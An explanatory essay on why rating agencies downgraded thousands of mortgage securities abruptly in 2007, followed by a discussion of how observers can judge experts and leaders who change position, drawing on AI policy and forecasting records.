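Credit rating agencies try not to change their published grades often, unlike Federal Reserve officials, who revise their forecasts every three months. In July 2007 the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), began to downgrade securities backed by American home loans, hundreds at first and then thousands, many of them only about a year old. The agencies had badly misjudged the housing market, but their habit of keeping ratings stable also made the change more abrupt.

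### What a rating means

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's grades run from AAA ("triple-A") through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to CCC, with D for a borrower that has defaulted. Plus and minus signs divide most grades further, and one step on this finer scale is called a notch. Moody's has a similar scale that starts at Aaa. Investors call ratings of BBB− or higher investment grade and anything lower junk.

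Ratings rank borrowers without giving probabilities, but observers can count how many borrowers in each grade default. *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) did this for companies that S&P rated between 1981 and 2001. Within three years, 32% of companies rated B had defaulted, compared with 5.3% of those rated BB and 0.5% of those rated BBB. Almost none of those rated A+ or higher had defaulted. Investors who saw a triple-A grade on a mortgage security had reason to think it nearly riskless.

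### Pools and layers

A bank can put thousands of home loans into a pool and sell investors the right to the borrowers' payments. It divides these rights into layers, or tranches. Losses fall on the bottom layer first and reach the top layer only after wiping out everything below it. Before the crisis, the top layers, rated triple-A, typically made up 80% to 95% of a pool of risky loans.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans. Each has a 5% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, and otherwise repays $1. The bottom layer takes the first $10 of losses, the middle layer the next $10, and the top layer the rest.

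| Layer | Chance of a loss if defaults are independent | Chance of a loss if a slump can cause many at once |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom ($10) | 99% | 88% |
| Middle ($10) | 1.1% | 10% |
| Top ($80) | About 1 in 50 million | 9.9% |

The middle column assumes that one borrower's default makes another's no more likely. The right-hand column assumes a 90% chance of a healthy housing market, in which each loan has a 2% chance of defaulting, and a 10% chance of a national slump, in which each has a 32% chance. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%), but the top layer is now almost as likely to suffer a loss as the middle one, because a slump usually causes losses in both. Real lenders recover some money by selling the borrower's house, but they recover less in a slump, which makes the problem worse.

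Banks then bought lower layers from many pools and cut them into layers again, which they sold as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed that this repackaging amplifies mistakes about the original loans. They argued that most of the securities could have earned high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident that they could estimate both the risk of default and how correlated defaults would be.

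Waldmann's *Find the Mistake* repeats an example with the same 100 loans, in which one layer fails if ten or more of them default. If each loan has a 5% chance of default and defaults are independent, the layer has a 2.8% chance of failing. A CDO layer is then built from 100 such layers, each from a different pool, and fails only if ten or more of them fail. The chance of that is about 0.05%. But if each loan's chance of default is actually 6%, the original layer's chance of failure rises to 7.8% and the CDO layer's to about 25%. Underestimating each loan's chance of default by one percentage point therefore means underestimating the CDO layer's risk by a factor of hundreds, even when defaults are independent.

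### The downgrades

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, calls the scale of the 2007 downgrades unprecedented in American financial markets. The first downgrades mostly affected the lower layers of mortgage securities. National Mortgage News reported that in October 2007 Moody's downgraded $33.4 billion of securities issued in 2006 and backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit records), or 7.8% of the original value of such securities. At the same time, Moody's affirmed the ratings of $258.6 billion of triple-A securities, about 60% of the original total, and said it now expected "less future rating volatility", subject to a condition about home prices.

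The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 layers of pooled debt, including mortgages, in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third of these had been rated triple-A. But more than half of all the layers Moody's rated were triple-A, so those with the top rating were still less likely than others to be downgraded.

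A downgraded security also doesn't necessarily lose money. *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig on mortgage securities without government backing. By the end of 2013, losses on these securities totalled less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their value before the crisis. Triple-A securities lost only 2.3% on average, and subprime ones did better than most. Yet in mid-2008, investors were selling triple-A subprime securities from 2007 at half their face value. Those investors were probably either too pessimistic or in urgent need of cash.

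These figures make the agencies' forecasts look less bad than the 83% does, but don't vindicate them. An average loss of 2.3% would be small for most investments, but these were supposed to be almost riskless. The loss might also have been larger without the government's emergency support for the economy. Ospina and Uhlig also left out CDOs, whose ratings were the most sensitive to mistakes about the loans.

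### What the agencies got wrong

The agencies' models underestimated how correlated defaults would be. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, good results in some regions were supposed to offset losses in others, but the securities turned out to be highly correlated. The assumption is reasonable when people default because of a divorce or a local factory closure, but not when house prices fall across the country, because borrowers everywhere then owe more than their homes are worth and can't refinance. CDOs made the concentration worse. On average, about 70% of a housing-backed CDO consisted of securities backed directly by home loans, and another 19% consisted of layers of other housing-backed CDOs. About three-quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006.

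Nicolas Weill, who led Moody's monitoring of mortgage securities in 2007, told the commission that at the start of that year Moody's had thought the securities it rated had "sufficient credit protection" (Weill 2010, *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). But the agencies had also been publishing warnings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* quotes Moody's chief executive as telling Congress that the company had warned of growing risks since July 2003. In September 2005, S&P published a report called "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?"

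Those warnings are hard to reconcile with the ratings. In the example above, if an agency gave a severe slump a 1% chance instead of 10%, the top layer would still have about a 1% chance of a loss, twice the three-year default rate of a company rated BBB. An agency that believed its own warnings and still awarded triple-A must have expected any slump to be mild. If 15% of borrowers default in a slump instead of 32%, the top layer avoids any loss about 93% of the time.

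S&P said in its defence that it hadn't foreseen how fast and how far the housing market would fall (HousingWire, *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*). That is plausible, but a triple-A rating depended more on the severity of a slump than on anything else. There were also reasons for concern before July 2007. By 2006, homes were less affordable than at any time in the previous 20 years. *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report* (Calculated Risk, 2011) quotes the commission's finding that the share of borrowers who defaulted within months of taking out a loan nearly doubled between the summer of 2006 and late 2007. Most ratings didn't change during the many months in which the news was getting worse.

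### How a gradual change becomes a jump

Rating agencies keep ratings stable on purpose. They say they look "through the cycle", which means ignoring changes in a borrower's finances that are likely to be temporary. *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2004) found that this explains only part of the stability. The agencies also seem to wait until a rating is clearly out of date, and then correct only part of the error.

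To measure this, Altman and Rijken used public financial data, such as profits, debts and share prices, to estimate what each company's rating would be if S&P updated it continuously. They then looked for the rule that best reproduced S&P's actual rating changes. Under that rule, S&P changes a rating only after the estimate has drifted 1.8 notches from it. S&P then closes 70% of the gap if the company has got worse and 60% if it has improved.

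Suppose analysts' assessment of a company falls by half a notch each quarter. Real ratings move in whole notches, but the table uses fractions to show how the rule works.

| Quarter | Change in assessment since the start | Gap before any action | Change in published rating since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
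| 5 | −2.5 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| 6 | −3.0 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| 7 | −3.5 | 2.1 | −2.9 |

The analysts never revise their view by more than half a notch at a time, but investors see no rating change for nine months, then a downgrade of 1.4 notches, then another period without change.

The rule also makes ratings predictable. After the downgrade in quarter 4, the rating is still 0.6 notches too high. Suppose the analysts' assessment is equally likely to rise or fall from then on. A further fall of 1.2 notches would trigger a second downgrade, while an upgrade would take a rise of 2.4 notches, so the downgrade comes first two times out of three. The published rating therefore lacks the martingale property that the assessment has. Altman and Rijken saw this pattern in real data, where downgraded companies lost about another 0.3 notches on average over most of the next two years.

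Companies usually get into trouble at different times, so their downgrades are spread out. In Altman and Rijken's data, about 3% of ratings fell in a typical quarter. But the agencies had rated the mortgage securities of 2006 within months of each other, using the same models and similar forecasts of house prices. Suppose 1,000 such securities start with accurate ratings, and bad news about house prices lowers the assessment of each by 0.3 notches a month. After six months each rating is 1.8 notches above the assessment and the agency hasn't changed any of them, but in the seventh month it downgrades all 1,000.

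Altman and Rijken studied only companies, so the threshold for mortgage securities may have been different. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* gives evidence of another cause of delay. The agencies updated their models for new mortgage securities but did not use the updated models to re-rate existing ones. If nobody reruns the model, the assessment itself goes out of date, and the eventual correction can be much larger than 1.8 notches.

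The size of the downgrades helps to separate the two explanations. The Senate report found that the agencies cut the vast majority of the triple-A ratings to junk, and BB+, the highest junk grade, is ten notches below AAA. A threshold of 1.8 notches could have hidden less than a fifth of that fall. The rest had to come from a large change in the agencies' view of the loans, whether they changed their minds in 2007 or had earlier failed to work out what their newer models implied. The stability rules can explain why so many downgrades came late and together, but not why they were so large.

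### Why investors want stable ratings

Without the threshold and the focus on the long term, ratings would change far more often. Altman and Rijken estimated that about 40% of companies would get a new rating every quarter if S&P responded fully to each company's risk of defaulting within a year. Ignoring temporary changes in risk reduces this to 27%, and the threshold and partial correction reduce it to about 5%. If changes in different quarters were unrelated, about 87% of companies would get a new rating within a year at the 40% rate, and about one in five would at the 5% rate.

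Frequent rating changes would be expensive for a pension fund that may own only highly rated debt, because it would have to keep selling securities and buying them back. Regulators also base banks' capital requirements partly on ratings, so widespread downgrades can force many investors to sell at once, which lowers prices and causes further losses. Agencies are cautious for their own sake too, because reversing a rating soon after changing it makes them look foolish, even if the borrower's finances did change twice. Altman and Rijken summarise this attitude as "better to be late and right, than fast and wrong".

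Keeping ratings stable makes them less accurate in the short term. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking of companies and 100 is a perfect one, the stability policy lowered the score for predicting defaults within a year by about 8 points, and the agencies' better information offset only 2 of them. When Altman and Rijken looked six years ahead, ratings did slightly better than the models based on public data. A slow rating may therefore suit a pension fund that holds bonds for years, but a bank that lends for a few months would do better with another measure.

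Stable ratings can also increase the forced selling they are meant to prevent. If an agency ignores small changes, a small fall in house prices won't force anyone to sell, but if it then has to downgrade thousands of securities together, many investors have to sell in the same weeks. Agencies can reduce this problem by publishing an "outlook" or putting a security on a watchlist when their assessment has changed but the rating hasn't, so that a fund could start to adjust before it had to. Altman and Rijken cite research in which ratings predicted defaults significantly better once these signals were included.

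### Who paid for the ratings

The banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. A bank could sell a security for more if a larger share of it was rated triple-A, and it could take its business to another agency if it didn't like the rating. According to a statement from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the revenue of the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities. The subcommittee accused the agencies of letting Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money".

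Former Moody's analysts also blamed the company's pursuit of market share for the poor performance of its ratings, according to *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2010). Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006 alone. Former employees may exaggerate or hold grudges, but there is statistical evidence too. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that layers rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks had shopped around for the most generous agency.

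Shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. Suppose a triple-A layer needs a cushion of 20% below it, and three agencies estimate 16%, 20% and 24%. Their average is right, but the bank hires the agency that asks for 16%, because a smaller cushion lets it sell more triple-A securities, and investors see only that most optimistic estimate.

The payment system doesn't fully explain the mortgage ratings. Companies also pay for the ratings of their own bonds, and those ratings were good at identifying safe borrowers. The agencies may have resisted pressure from companies better because they had thousands of corporate clients, while a few investment banks brought them most of the mortgage business. Some of those banks also believed the ratings. The commission found that Merrill Lynch held mortgage securities it thought were extremely safe, and lost billions of dollars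 on them. A bank that knew its ratings were false would have been more eager to sell the securities.

Government regulators made the same kind of mistake. The commission reported that they kept rating financial firms as safe and sound while troubles mounted, "often downgrading them just before their collapse". Although regulators don't sell ratings to banks, the commission criticised a system in which banks could choose their regulator, so some supervisors had a similar reason to be lenient.

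Payment also can't explain why the downgrades began in July 2007. Banks had been paying the agencies for years and still wanted high ratings that month. The downgrades destroyed much of the business that had doubled the agencies' revenue, so the agencies weren't downgrading to please their customers. The fees more likely delayed the downgrades, because agencies earned money by rating new securities quickly and gained much less by re-examining old ones.

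Congress changed the law on rating agencies in 2010 but let issuers go on paying them. Paul Kanjorski, a former congressman who helped write that part of the law, told the Center for Public Integrity that the resulting change had been "minuscule".

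## Whom to trust after a change of position

Rating agencies delay downgrades partly because reversing one soon afterwards would make them look foolish. Politicians, chief executives and scientists also worry about looking foolish if they change position, and experiments suggest that they are often right to. This worry gives them a reason to hide their changes of mind, so an observer who trusts whoever has been most consistent may be trusting the person who hides them best.

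### How audiences react

*Mind changing can be risky* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes fifteen experiments by Kreps, Laurin and Merritt with more than 5,500 American participants. Each participant read about a political or business leader who took a position and later dropped it. Some leaders had originally given a moral reason, such as justice, and others a practical one, such as cost. Participants judged the leaders who dropped a moral position more hypocritical than those who dropped a practical one. Every leader in this comparison had switched, so it shows the extra penalty for abandoning a moral position but not how much people dislike a change of mind in itself.

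The evidence of other damage is weaker, and people can still vote for a politician they consider a hypocrite. The researchers also said these leaders seemed less effective and less worthy of support. But by the researchers' own count, which Fritz quotes, the difference was statistically significant in only 5 of 15 experiments for effectiveness and 3 of 5 for support.

Kreps and her colleagues tested several things that might make people judge the leader less harshly. It made no difference if the leader appealed to the same moral value before and after the change, or didn't need popular support. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) reports that even participants who agreed with the new position thought the leader hypocritical, though slightly less so. A story about a transforming experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, did help,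 in that participants thought the leader more courageous, though still hypocritical.

Jacob Teeny and two colleagues suspected that when people call someone a hypocrite, they are reacting to surprise as much as to immorality. In one of their experiments, described in Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023), a man who had strongly championed chocolate ice cream served vanilla at a party. Participants thought him more hypocritical than a man who had only mildly preferred chocolate. In another, a man voted for the death penalty after opposing it, and participants were more lenient if they knew he had accidentally attended a talk in its favour. If Teeny is right, people should judge an expert who says "70%" less harshly for a later change of position than one who says "certainly", because they would be less surprised by it.

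Gooch asked nearly 2,700 Americans to rate an imaginary politician who had campaigned to let more asylum seekers into the United States. The politician's average favourability was 49 during the campaign. It rose to 53.3 if the politician kept the same position in office and fell to 42.8 if the politician switched. So about two-fifths of the 10.5-point gap was a reward for consistency, and the rest was a penalty for switching. The experiment combined a broken promise with a changed belief, so participants may have disliked the broken promise more than the change itself. Favourability after a switch was higher, at about 46.5, when participants read that voters or the media had accused the politician of flip-flopping.

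Some leaders may escape the penalty. Croco, McDonald and Turitto (2019), in *Freedom to Flip-Flop*, argue that Americans' opinions of Donald Trump are so entrenched that his reversals don't change them. He may be unusual. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf point out in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that earlier research had consistently found that supporters of all parties disapprove of leaders who endanger their country's credibility. If Croco and colleagues are right about Trump, he had little to lose with voters when he reversed himself over frontier models in 2026, and so had little reason to wait for strong evidence first.

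As Fritz points out, such experiments omit the details by which people recognise a sincere change. Biden's reversal on abortion funding is an example. In March 2019 his campaign said that he supported the ban on federal funding, and in May he told a woman at an event that it "can't stay". In early June the campaign said that he had misunderstood her and still supported the ban. Later that week he came out against the ban. An experiment would probably have described him only as a politician who used to support the ban and now opposes it.

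Participants who knew the whole sequence might well have trusted Biden less, so the missing details don't always make the experiments too harsh on leaders. Those details also can't easily explain the gap between moral and practical reasons, because participants knew equally little about both groups of leaders. But Fritz is right that nobody should use these experiments to estimate the size of the penalty.

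He also hopes that voters can learn to recognise sincerity from a leader's face, voice and conduct over time. The evidence on faces and voices alone is discouraging. In research he cites, people told lies from truth 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, an observer who is 50% confident that a speaker is sincere should be only 54% confident after watching an interview that seems sincere.

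### Why experts hide their updates

People whose careers depend on seeming competent have a further reason to exaggerate or understate their changes of mind. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts an investment over time while others judge the manager's ability from those adjustments. At first the manager overreacts to new information, because a large change suggests excellent information and there are no earlier decisions to disown. Later the manager underreacts, because a large change suggests that the earlier decisions were bad. A commentator who has just started writing about AI and one with a ten-year record could therefore hold identical beliefs and announce updates of very different sizes.

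Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, described the temptation to repeat an old answer with a simple formula. In their model, some people know the right answer from the start, while others are unsure and learn as they go. Those who know never change their answer, so anyone who does change reveals that they were unsure. Call the share of people who know the answer α. Getting the answer right is worth 1, and convincing everyone that you are one of the people who know is worth β. If an unsure person now gives their first answer a probability of l, it pays them to repeat it when

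α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

For example, suppose half of all people know the answer and β is 1, so the left side is 0.5. Someone who now thinks their first answer has only a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 by repeating it and gains 0.5 in reputation. They will therefore keep defending an answer they think is probably wrong, and will admit they have changed their mind only when they give that answer less than a 25% chance. An observer would see no change in their stated answer while their confidence in it fell from 50% to 25%.

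Falk and Zimmermann (2017) then ran experiments, reported in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, and concluded that people do associate consistency with skill. In one experiment, some participants made a series of estimates, and others chose which of two estimators to use for a further task. The choosers tended to pick the more consistent estimator. The estimators seem to have expected this, because their answers were more consistent when someone was choosing between them than when nobody was. Mental laziness or a private dislike of contradicting oneself wouldn't explain the difference, because either would have affected both situations equally. In a second experiment, people who had committed themselves to an estimate before receiving useful information used that information less than people who hadn't, and earned less as a result.

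Changing one's mind can also be a sign of talent. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, considers experts whose information improves over time, and improves faster if they are talented. Talented experts trust their later information enough to admit a change, while mediocre ones are more tempted to repeat their first answer and gamble that it was right.

For example, suppose there are equal numbers of talented and mediocre experts, and new information contradicts the first answer of 40% of the talented and 50% of the mediocre. If everyone were honest, a change of mind would be a slight sign of mediocrity. But if half of the mediocre experts whose answers were contradicted refuse to change them, only 25% of all mediocre experts change, and an expert who changes is about 62% likely to be talented. Li expects this pattern where decisions depend heavily on accuracy, as in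 wars and major economic reforms, and expects consistency to earn more respect where less depends on accuracy.

So officials can fake consistency. An official who has expressed the same view of AI risk for five years may have forecast those years well, ignored what happened in them, or privately changed their mind. Asking the official today what they used to think won't show which is true. In Li's model, an expert who has to give both an early and a late opinion at the end gives the late one twice, and so appears both consistent and right. Observers therefore need a record of the early opinion that the expert made when they held it.

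### Working back from a reversal to its cause

When an actor publicly reverses position, an observer can use probability to work out why. Suppose a minister stops supporting licences for frontier models. Before looking into it, the observer thinks there is a 40% chance that new evidence caused the switch, a 40% chance that changed incentives did, and a 20% chance that the minister has realised their earlier forecast was poor.

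The observer then learns that the minister switched just after a change of government, when there had been no public news about AI. That timing would be quite likely if the minister was responding to incentives, but unlikely otherwise. Later the observer learns that some of the minister's opponents, who have opposite interests, moved in the same direction. That would be likely if there was new evidence the public hadn't seen, and unlikely if the minister was only trying to please the new government.

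| | New evidence | Changed incentives | Poor earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of the timing, given this cause | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Belief after learning the timing | 15% | 77% | 8% |
| Chance that opponents move, given this cause | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Belief after learning both | 46% | 38% | 15% |

The observer gets the third row by multiplying each starting belief by the chance below it, which gives 0.04, 0.20 and 0.02, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.26. The fifth row comes from the third in the same way.

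An observer who considered only the timing would have been fairly sure that the minister was an opportunist. After the second clue, new evidence is the most likely explanation, but its probability is still below 50%. The result also depends on whether the opponents' interests really run the other way. If they too hoped to win favour with the new government, the chance of their moving for that reason might be 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the observer should still put the probability of changed incentives at 65%. This is why Microsoft and AMD's agreement with Altman about prior approval in 2025 meant so little.

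The percentages add up to about 100 only because the example allows a single cause, but real causes can overlap. A new government might appoint the adviser who points out evidence that the minister had overlooked for years, in which case all three explanations are partly true. The observer can then ask separately whether the minister would have switched without the evidence and whether the minister would have switched without the election. The observer can consistently be 70% sure that the evidence was necessary and 80% sure that the election was, since the minister may have needed both.

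### Being early

Another shortcut is to trust whoever held the now popular view first. Lewis gives an example of how this can mislead. A well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. Someone else, who knows no more than the crowd, says 99% every time. As the evidence comes in, the crowd's forecast rises towards that person's on nine of the ten questions, so the person looks prescient. But the crowd scores better on Brier's original scale, with 0.180 to the person's 0.196 (lower is better).

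The overconfident person beats the crowd's score by about 0.02 on each of the nine events that happen, then scores 0.34 worse than the crowd on the one that doesn't. That miss can take a while to come, since there is a 73% chance that the first three questions all go the person's way.

People who warned about AI years before it was fashionable deserve the same scrutiny. If someone predicted in 2020 that criminals would use AI to hack companies, they may have understood the technology unusually well, or they may have predicted disaster from every new technology. Their other predictions from 2020 would help distinguish between the two.

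### What scored forecasts have shown

Scored forecasts are the best evidence an observer can use, followed by conditions the actor stated in advance, an explanation of the earlier error, matching changes in related views, and actions that require sacrifice. Scores come first because they measure accuracy directly and are hard to fake, provided someone recorded the forecasts at the time and scored all of them.

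The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows what can be learned from scoring forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and specialists predicted results on three tests of language models and when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
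|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the specialists did better all four times. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. They aren't, because AI's faster-than-expected improvement affected all of them. If they count as a single result, the odds in the specialists' favour are nearer 3 to 1.

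Specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved. The specialists expected faster technological progress in both AI and climate technology, which helped them with AI and hurt them with climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Their better results on AI therefore don't show that they forecast better in general.

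A contest Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 suggests that some people learn from their mistakes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both began by badly underestimating AI's test scores. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. Someone who has corrected an error may be a better guide than someone with a similar record who has not.

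*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had done somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18. Despite having a commercial reason to exaggerate, they were more accurate than most people without one.

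Progress in mathematics was an even bigger surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted such progress, and notes that Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy". Marcus had no AI model to sell, which made him a useful witness on whether licensing was a good idea, but not a better forecaster of AI's abilities. Similarly, the company leaders' good record of forecasting AI's abilities is weak evidence of whether their safeguards will work.

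### The limits of scores for rare catastrophes

Forecasters' accuracy scores have so far given almost no indication of whose views on catastrophe are right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of various long-run risks. Among 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that those who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

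Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does little to show which expert to trust. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% per decade and another puts it at 10%. A decade without one is 99% likely on the first view and 90% likely on the second, so an observer who began evenly divided should move only to 52% in favour of the first expert. Reaching 95% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would be evidence for the second expert, but there may be no survivors to use it.

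Observers can instead score forecasts of the events that would probably precede a catastrophe. An expert who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe should usually expect more serious accidents, more models that evade their safeguards, and faster growth in dangerous abilities than an expert who sees a 1% chance. Those forecasts can resolve within a year or two, but they are an imperfect substitute because two experts can agree about every accident and still disagree about whether accidents lead to catastrophe.

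AI has recently made outside estimates much cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A journalist could ask such a system how much a new test result should change the probability of a serious cyberattack, and compare the answer with how far a minister's position had moved. However, researchers don't yet know how well these systems handle less conventional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Most arguments about AI policy raise questions of this kind, because they concern what would happen if a government adopted a rule.

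### Judging people who have no scores

Most politicians and executives have never made a forecast that anyone could score, so the most useful evidence about them is a condition they stated in advance. An actor who has said what would change their position can't choose a flattering reason afterwards. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause let outsiders see exactly what the company gave up when it withdrew the promise. If Teeny is right about surprise, stating a condition should also make an honest reversal less damaging, because the audience has been warned. Conditions are weaker evidence than scores because many are never met, and because the actor chooses the wording and can change it.

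The next reason to trust someone who has changed position is that they explain their earlier error, as Todd does well for his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He identifies two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the earlier, slower one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

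This kind of explanation is useful because it implies that the person will forecast differently from now on, and others can check whether they do. Todd reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate, though this is his own assessment. "Nobody could have seen this coming" may be true, but it gives others nothing to check. Still, a fluent explanation is easy to invent, so it counts for less than a condition the actor wrote down beforehand.

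Beliefs are connected, so a real change in one should usually show up in others. A company that stops supporting licences because it now thinks AI is less dangerous should also expect fewer accidents and see less need to spend money preventing them. If it doubled its security budget in the same month, its stated reason is hard to believe. In 2025 Altman dropped his support for licensing while becoming more confident that very capable AI was close, which is one reason to doubt that he changed his position because he had lowered his estimate of AI's abilities. However, outsiders often have to guess which views should change together, and a careful actor can adjust its other statements to match.

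Action that involves a sacrifice is last on the list because it is evidence of sincerity more than of accuracy, as with Hinton's departure from Google. It belongs near the top for an observer who only wants to know whether a company means what it says. But the sacrifice has to be real, and outsiders often can't measure it, as with Anthropic's six-week delay.

### Two advisers who now agree

Suppose a government is choosing between two advisers, Anna and Ben, who both put the chance of a serious AI disaster within ten years at 20%. Anna has said 20% for five years. Ben said 5% five years ago and has gradually moved up. Audiences would probably prefer Anna, and she deserves some credit if today's evidence supports 20%, because she started closer to it.

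However, her record doesn't show how she reached that figure or what would make her change it. If she also predicted the main developments of the past five years, she had good reason to keep her estimate roughly where it was. If those developments surprised her as much as they surprised Ben and she still didn't change her estimate, she may not be taking in new information, or may be protecting her reputation. Ben has at least shown that he will revise his estimate in public, and if he did so in small, frequent steps, he resembles the more accurate forecasters in the geopolitical tournaments. But he has only raised his estimate so far, so the government doesn't know whether he would lower it as readily.

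As long as the two advisers agree, the government doesn't have to choose between their estimates. It can ask each of them now for the probabilities of a dozen events whose outcomes will be known within a year, and for one finding that would lower their estimate from 20% to 10%.
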